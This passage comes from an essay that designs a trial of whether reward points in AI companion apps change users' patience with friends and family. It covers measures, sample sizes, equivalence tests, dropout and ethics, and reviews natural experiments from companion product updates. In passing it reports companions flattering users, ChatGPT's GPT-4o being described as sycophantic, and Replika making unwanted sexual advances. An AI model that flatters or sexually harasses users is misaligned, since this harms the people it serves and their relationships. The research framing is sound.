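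The team's main measure is therefore how patient other people find the participant. Before random assignment, each participant names two people who see them often, such as a sister and a flatmate. Naming them early stops participants from picking whoever is most impressed with them at the end. Both raters answer the same ten questions about the participant's behaviour over the past month, such as how often the participant interrupts.

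These raters don't know which group the participant is in. The participant may well tell them about the character and its outfits, but that won't reveal whether the participant is in the contingent or the yoked group, which is the comparison that matters most, because users in both groups collect points without knowing why. However, the raters may be slow to revise their opinion of someone they have known for years. In the PEACH trial, friends and relatives mostly noticed less change than participants did.

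The second measure is a video call with an actor posing as a stranger, who tells a long-winded story about trouble at work. Coders who don't know which group each participant is in count interruptions and follow-up questions in the recording. A different actor tells a different story each time, so participants can't improve through practice. The team also delays the call by several minutes and records how participants treat the apologetic technician. The designs that Galizzi and Whitmarsh review include experiments in which people don't know that researchers are watching, since being watched can change how people behave. Participants must agree beforehand that parts of the study will be unannounced, and the team explains those parts afterwards.

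Daily reports come third. Each evening for a week at each stage of the trial, participants answer a few questions on their phones, such as whether they cut anyone off that day. People can recall one day more easily than a typical month, and seven days show more of a disposition than one call does. But the reports still miss any interruptions that participants don't notice themselves making.

The team's one primary result, named in advance, is the difference between the contingent and yoked groups in the average rating by friends and relatives six months after the points stop. The team also publishes beforehand how it will average the ten questions and what it will do if only one rater replies, so it can't choose among scores after seeing the data, as researchers could with noise blasts.

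Chat records show whether the points made users more patient in the app. Suppose yoked users ask 5 patient questions per chat and contingent users ask 8, or 60% more. With the stranger, yoked users ask 4.0 and contingent users ask 4.2, or 5% more. Galizzi and Whitmarsh call the ratio of the second increase to the first the elasticity of the spillover. Here it is 0.05/0.60, or about 0.08, so only a twelfth of the proportional increase carried over. If the two groups had been equally patient in the app, neither would have had extra patience to carry over, so the team could not learn from an equal result with the stranger whether patience carries over.

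### Six and twelve months later

The team tests everyone before the trial, at six and twelve weeks, and again six and twelve months after the points stop. Lally's volunteers also practised their healthy habits for twelve weeks, and a trial of two or three weeks could miss a habit that was still forming. The team runs the twelve-week tests at least a day after the last chat with points, because a good mood from the chat might otherwise be mistaken for patience.

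For two more weeks, the character stays but awards no points. If users whose points had depended on asking patient questions now ask fewer of them, the habit is already fading within the app. The team then closes the app, as it told participants at sign-up that it would. If anyone is still more patient six months later, it can't be because they are still getting points or a pleasant chat every evening.

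Galizzi and Whitmarsh suggest following people for three or six months after an intervention to find out whether they have formed habits. Some participants will have moved to another companion by then, so researchers would need to ask which companions they have used since.

### How many people

Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, give the standard formula for the number of people needed in each of two groups. With the effect written as Cohen's d, it is

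n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false positive, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (80% power). Detecting an effect of 0.2 requires 393 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.1 requires 1,570, because halving the effect quadruples the number of people required.

The study would need 1,570 people per group still taking part at the end. In the Character.AI study, only about 37% of participants answered the survey a year later. At the same dropout rate, the team would need to recruit about 4,230 people per group.

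Measuring participants before the trial as well as at the end reduces the number needed, because some of the final variation between people was there at the start. If the two measurements correlate at r and the team adjusts for the first, it needs only 1 − r² times as many people, so a correlation of 0.5 reduces the sample by a quarter. In a trial of exercises for shoulder pain, this adjustment reduced the required sample from 45 people per group to 34.

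Walters and colleagues calculated 464 correlations between baseline and follow-up scores from 20 health trials. The average was 0.50 overall and 0.46 for measurements taken twelve months after random assignment, but the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.91. They warn against automatically reducing the sample size by a quarter. Their trials used patients' reports of their own health, and ratings of patience by a sister and a flatmate may be less stable. The team should measure the correlation for these ratings in a small pilot.

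Noisy ratings also increase the number of participants needed. If half of the variation in the ratings is random error, a true effect of 0.2 will look like 0.14, and the team will need 785 people per group instead of 393. This is the main reason for using two raters and ten questions instead of one of each.

### Making a null result mean something

If the ratings don't differ reliably between the groups, the team can't conclude that the points had no effect, since the trial may have been too small. Psychologists often draw that conclusion anyway. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from a single journal, and almost all of them based the claim only on a result that wasn't statistically significant.

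An equivalence test instead checks whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. The team first sets the smallest effect that would matter, say 0.1 in either direction. It then tests whether the effect is reliably above −0.1 and below 0.1, which is the case when the 90% confidence interval, a range of plausible values around the result, lies entirely between those limits. The table shows three possible results with 1,713 people in each group.

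| Difference found (d) | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.04 to 0.08 | −0.05 to 0.09 | Any effect is too small to matter |
| 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.11 | −0.02 to 0.12 | Undecided |
| 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.14 | 0.01 to 0.15 | There is an effect, and it may be large enough to matter |

A larger trial can show that an effect is real but too small to matter. With 5,000 people per group, a difference of 0.06 would have a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.10, entirely above zero and with its upper end just below the limit.

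The limit of 0.1 needs a justification. Where neither theory nor practice provides one, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that researchers have the resources to detect. This is realistic, but it lets a poorly funded team dismiss larger effects than a well-funded one could. Medical researchers sometimes ask patients instead. According to *Making 'null effects' informative*, people with back pain start to say they feel "slightly better" when their pain falls by about 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale. The team could similarly find out how far a rating has to rise before a sister says the participant has become slightly more patient. But a shift too small for any sister to notice could still matter across millions of users, so a stricter limit of 0.1 seems right for the primary result.

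The next table brings the numbers together. The third column applies if the correlation with the first measurement is 0.46, and the fourth applies if, in addition, 37% of people stay.

| Aim | People per group at the end | With adjustment | To recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect an effect of 0.2 | 393 | 310 | 830 |
| Rule out an effect of 0.2 | 429 | 339 | 910 |
| Detect an effect of 0.1 | 1,570 | 1,238 | 3,330 |
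| Rule out an effect of 0.1 | 1,713 | 1,351 | 3,640 |

The numbers for ruling out an effect assume that the true effect is exactly zero. If it is 0.03, the team needs more people.

The contingent and yoked groups therefore need about 3,640 recruits each. The other two groups are for broader questions, and 830 people in each might be enough if the team accepts that it will miss effects below 0.2. The total is roughly 9,000 people. Zhao and colleagues paid participants $22.25 for completing all the surveys in their five-week study of giving up AI. Even at that rate, 9,000 people would cost about $200,000, and a trial that runs for more than a year would have to pay them much more. If 70% of people stayed instead of 37%, the team would need to recruit only about 4,700, so it is probably worth spending money to keep people in the trial.

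### Keeping the groups comparable

Dropout does more harm when it differs between groups. Galizzi and Whitmarsh illustrate their advice with a household waste study in Hangzhou, China, where one group of residents could earn "green scores" from a recycling firm for sorting their rubbish. After three months, 36 of the 100 people in that group remained, compared with 79 of the 100 in the control group.

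Losses like these can create the appearance of an effect where there is none. If the scores changed nobody but the least environmentally minded people always left first, the remaining 36 would be more environmentally minded than the remaining 79 by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. That is larger than nearly any effect that companion researchers have reported. Real dropout is less systematic, but even a tenth of that gap would be a problem for a trial designed to detect an effect of 0.1.

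The team pays people for answering surveys whether or not they still use the companion, and analyses everyone in their assigned group. Otherwise, impatient users who gave up on a rambling character would disappear from the contingent group's results. The team also collects several ways to contact each person, because the Character.AI study lost many participants when they left the recruitment website. Everyone starts with a trial week of surveys, so people who find it a nuisance can leave before random assignment. Yoking should also make dropout more even, since contingent and yoked users have equally rewarding apps. Zhao and colleagues had their control group give up AI for a day partly for the same reason, but that group still lost more people.

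Participants may also behave as they think the researchers want. Galizzi and Whitmarsh distinguish this from the extra effort people make simply because they are in a study, and from the effort control groups sometimes make to outdo the treatment group. For example, people without a companion might ring their sisters more often to show they don't need one. The team describes the trial as research on how people talk with AI characters and mixes the questions about patience with others. At the end, it asks participants what they think the study was about and whether their points followed a rule. If many contingent users worked out the rule, the trial has tested an open reward rather than a hidden one.

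Commercial companions can change during a trial. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5, then brought the old model back after protests, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. If a trial had been recruiting people in waves at the time, each wave could have used a companion with a different personality. A credible study would avoid this by running an open model on its own computers and never updating it. Kirk and colleagues similarly used an open model whose warmth they could set. The drawback is less realism, because the companion will seem dated next to commercial ones by the time the results appear.

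### Agreeing on the test beforehand

A registered report is a paper that a journal reviews and accepts before the researchers collect data, based on the question and the plan. The journal then publishes the paper whatever the results. This goes further than preregistration, which doesn't stop journals from rejecting a dull result.

Plans can still change for good reasons. Zhao and colleagues had planned to compare loneliness at the start and the end, but their main analysis also used all the surveys in between. They disclosed the change and reported that the planned kind of analysis gave similar estimates. Readers could judge the change only because the plan was public. Galizzi and Whitmarsh offer a checklist of 20 questions for researchers to answer before a spillover study, including how long they will follow people and how many they expect to drop out. The Hangzhou study did not report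 expected dropout or correct for testing 25 environmental behaviours at once.

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and say in advance what each expects. Daniel Kahneman and Matthew Killingsworth had published conflicting findings on whether happiness stops rising above a certain income. They reanalysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and reported in 2023 that happiness kept rising with income for most people but levelled off among the least happy. Both had been partly right, but comparing averages had hidden the difference between these groups.

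Supporters of the three views about companions could commit themselves to predictions like these.

| Result | Rewarded conduct becomes habit | People keep AI and people apart | Companions change expectations and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patience with people at 12 weeks, contingent against yoked | Higher | Equivalent | Equivalent |
| The same, six months after the points stop | Still higher | Equivalent | Equivalent |
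| Time with people during the trial, companion against none | No firm prediction | Equivalent | Less |
| Satisfaction with friends, companion against none | No firm prediction | Equivalent | Lower |

The collaborators would argue about the details, and they should do so before the trial. Those who expect habits to form might object that twelve weeks is too short, or that a university's character is too dull to teach users anything. If they don't raise these objections beforehand, they should accept the result. The last row is also an imperfect test of the third view, because people may raise their expectations only if the companion agrees with them, and a character that rambles and complains does little to flatter them.

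### What company records could add

Companies such as xAI could run part of this trial much more cheaply. A company that turned off the affection meter for a random half of new users would have two groups of thousands within days. Researchers could use its logs, which would contain every message, to measure how long people used the companion instead of relying on users' memory.

Linthicum (2026), in *AI Companions*, summarises a Stanford workshop for participants from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI. The resulting report calls for partnerships because companies have the real-world data and academics have the independence. The contract should protect that independence by giving the researchers the right to publish whatever they find and preventing the company from choosing which users or months they see.

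Logs also cover only what happens in the app, so they can show that users became more patient with the character but not with their friends and relatives. To measure change outside the app, the researchers need users' permission to link the logs to ratings by those friends and relatives. Users who agree are likely to differ from those who refuse, and people with something to hide in their chats will presumably refuse most often.

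### Rewarding cruelty, and testing children

The trial rewards patience, but critics mostly worry about companions that reward contempt. Testing that directly would mean awarding points for contempt, which an ethics committee would have good reason to refuse. If the critics are right, such a trial would make some participants crueller for a year or longer, and much of the harm would fall on their sisters, partners and colleagues, who never agreed to take part.

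Researchers have accepted some risk of this kind before. Lengersdorff and colleagues paid young men a bonus for killing characters in Grand Theft Auto, but the men played for only seven hours and the game was obviously fiction. Spending twelve weeks praising participants for insulting an ex-partner is much harder to defend.

A safer trial would remove a reward. Researchers could recruit people whose companions already flatter them and randomly give half of them a version that sometimes disagrees. If the critics are right, nobody would get a worse companion than they already had. Asking ChatGPT users to give up AI for a fortnight follows the same reasoning. However, the effects of a reward may persist after it is removed, so a null result could mean either that the companion's agreement never affected these people or that its effect had already become lasting.

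Any version of the trial needs an independent board that can see the results as they come in and stop the trial early. The team also needs consent from participants' friends and relatives, because they are giving information about themselves and their relationship with the participant.

If companions change anyone's character, they probably change children and teenagers most, since young people's traits are less settled. A trial with only adults could therefore find no effect and still miss one in minors, the group that most concerns lawmakers. But the same susceptibility makes it riskier to include minors, and a fourteen-year-old can't fully judge the risk of becoming a different sort of person. Parents can consent on a child's behalf, and the child should be free to refuse. Even so, the team should start with a trial of a few weeks that rewards something parents already teach, such as saying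 "please" to a voice assistant. The companion should not engage in romance or plead with the child to stay. Oregon's new law against using rewards to reinforce minors' behaviour may also apply to researchers who run their own companion there.

### When companies change the product

In a natural experiment, researchers study a change that somebody else made for other reasons. Companion companies often change their products in ways that no ethics committee would let a researcher try. The usual method compares people whom the change affected with similar people whom it didn't:

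effect = (after − before, affected) − (after − before, unaffected)

Suppose relatives' ratings of patience rise from 5.0 to 5.2 among users who lose a feature and from 5.1 to 5.2 among users of another app. The estimated effect of losing the feature is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. This estimate is correct only if the two groups' ratings would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

The best-known case came in February 2023, when Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play, including for adults outside Italy, after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes a study by De Freitas and colleagues of 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT. The posts were written before and after either this change or the arrival of GPT-5, which reportedly made ChatGPT cooler and less sycophantic. In the 30 days after each change, the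 share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT.

The study shows that many users were upset, but not whether they treated anyone differently. Reddit users may also be more enthusiastic about companions than most users are. Behaviour often increases briefly when a reward stops, so angry posts about losing one may be part of that burst and reveal little about the user's character a year later.

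Several things also changed at once when Replika restricted its chatbot. The update came amid hostile press coverage and an order against using Italians' personal data, according to *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), so users may have been reacting to the news too. The same study found that users had long complained of unwanted sexual advances from the chatbot, and that these complaints fell sharply after the restriction. The update therefore took a reward away from some users and removed a nuisance for others, so an average across both groups would describe neither. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, studied the update as a break in the companion's identity. If users felt they had lost a partner, their later behaviour might reflect grief rather than the end of a reward for flirting.

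The ChatGPT update is slightly better for studying the effects of agreement, because OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, restored it and then scheduled its final shutdown for February 13, 2026. If GPT-4o's agreeableness made users less willing to apologise, their willingness should have risen, fallen and risen again with these changes. An unrelated event is unlikely to produce the same pattern. But users chose whether to return to GPT-4o, and GPT-5 differed from it in ability as well as warmth.

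Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters in November 2025. Researchers could compare users who were just under 18 at the time with those just over it, since a few months of age should otherwise make little difference. But turning 18 often coincides with leaving school or home. Some teenagers will have lied about their age, and others will have moved to another app. The ban also removed the whole conversation, not only its rewards, so the comparison would test the effect of companions more than that of reinforcement.

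Oregon's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, may offer a closer test because it specifically targets rewards. Researchers could compare teenagers in Oregon with teenagers in a state that has no such law, before and after that date. The comparison would fail if companies ignored the law, or if they removed the rewards everywhere to avoid running two versions.

In all these cases, nobody had asked users' friends and relatives how patient the users were before the change. Researchers usually learn of an update when users do, and Character.AI gave only about a month's notice. Researchers could prepare by continuously following a few thousand companion users and collecting ratings from people close to them every three months. The next time a company removed a meter or changed a character's personality, they would already have ratings from before the change.
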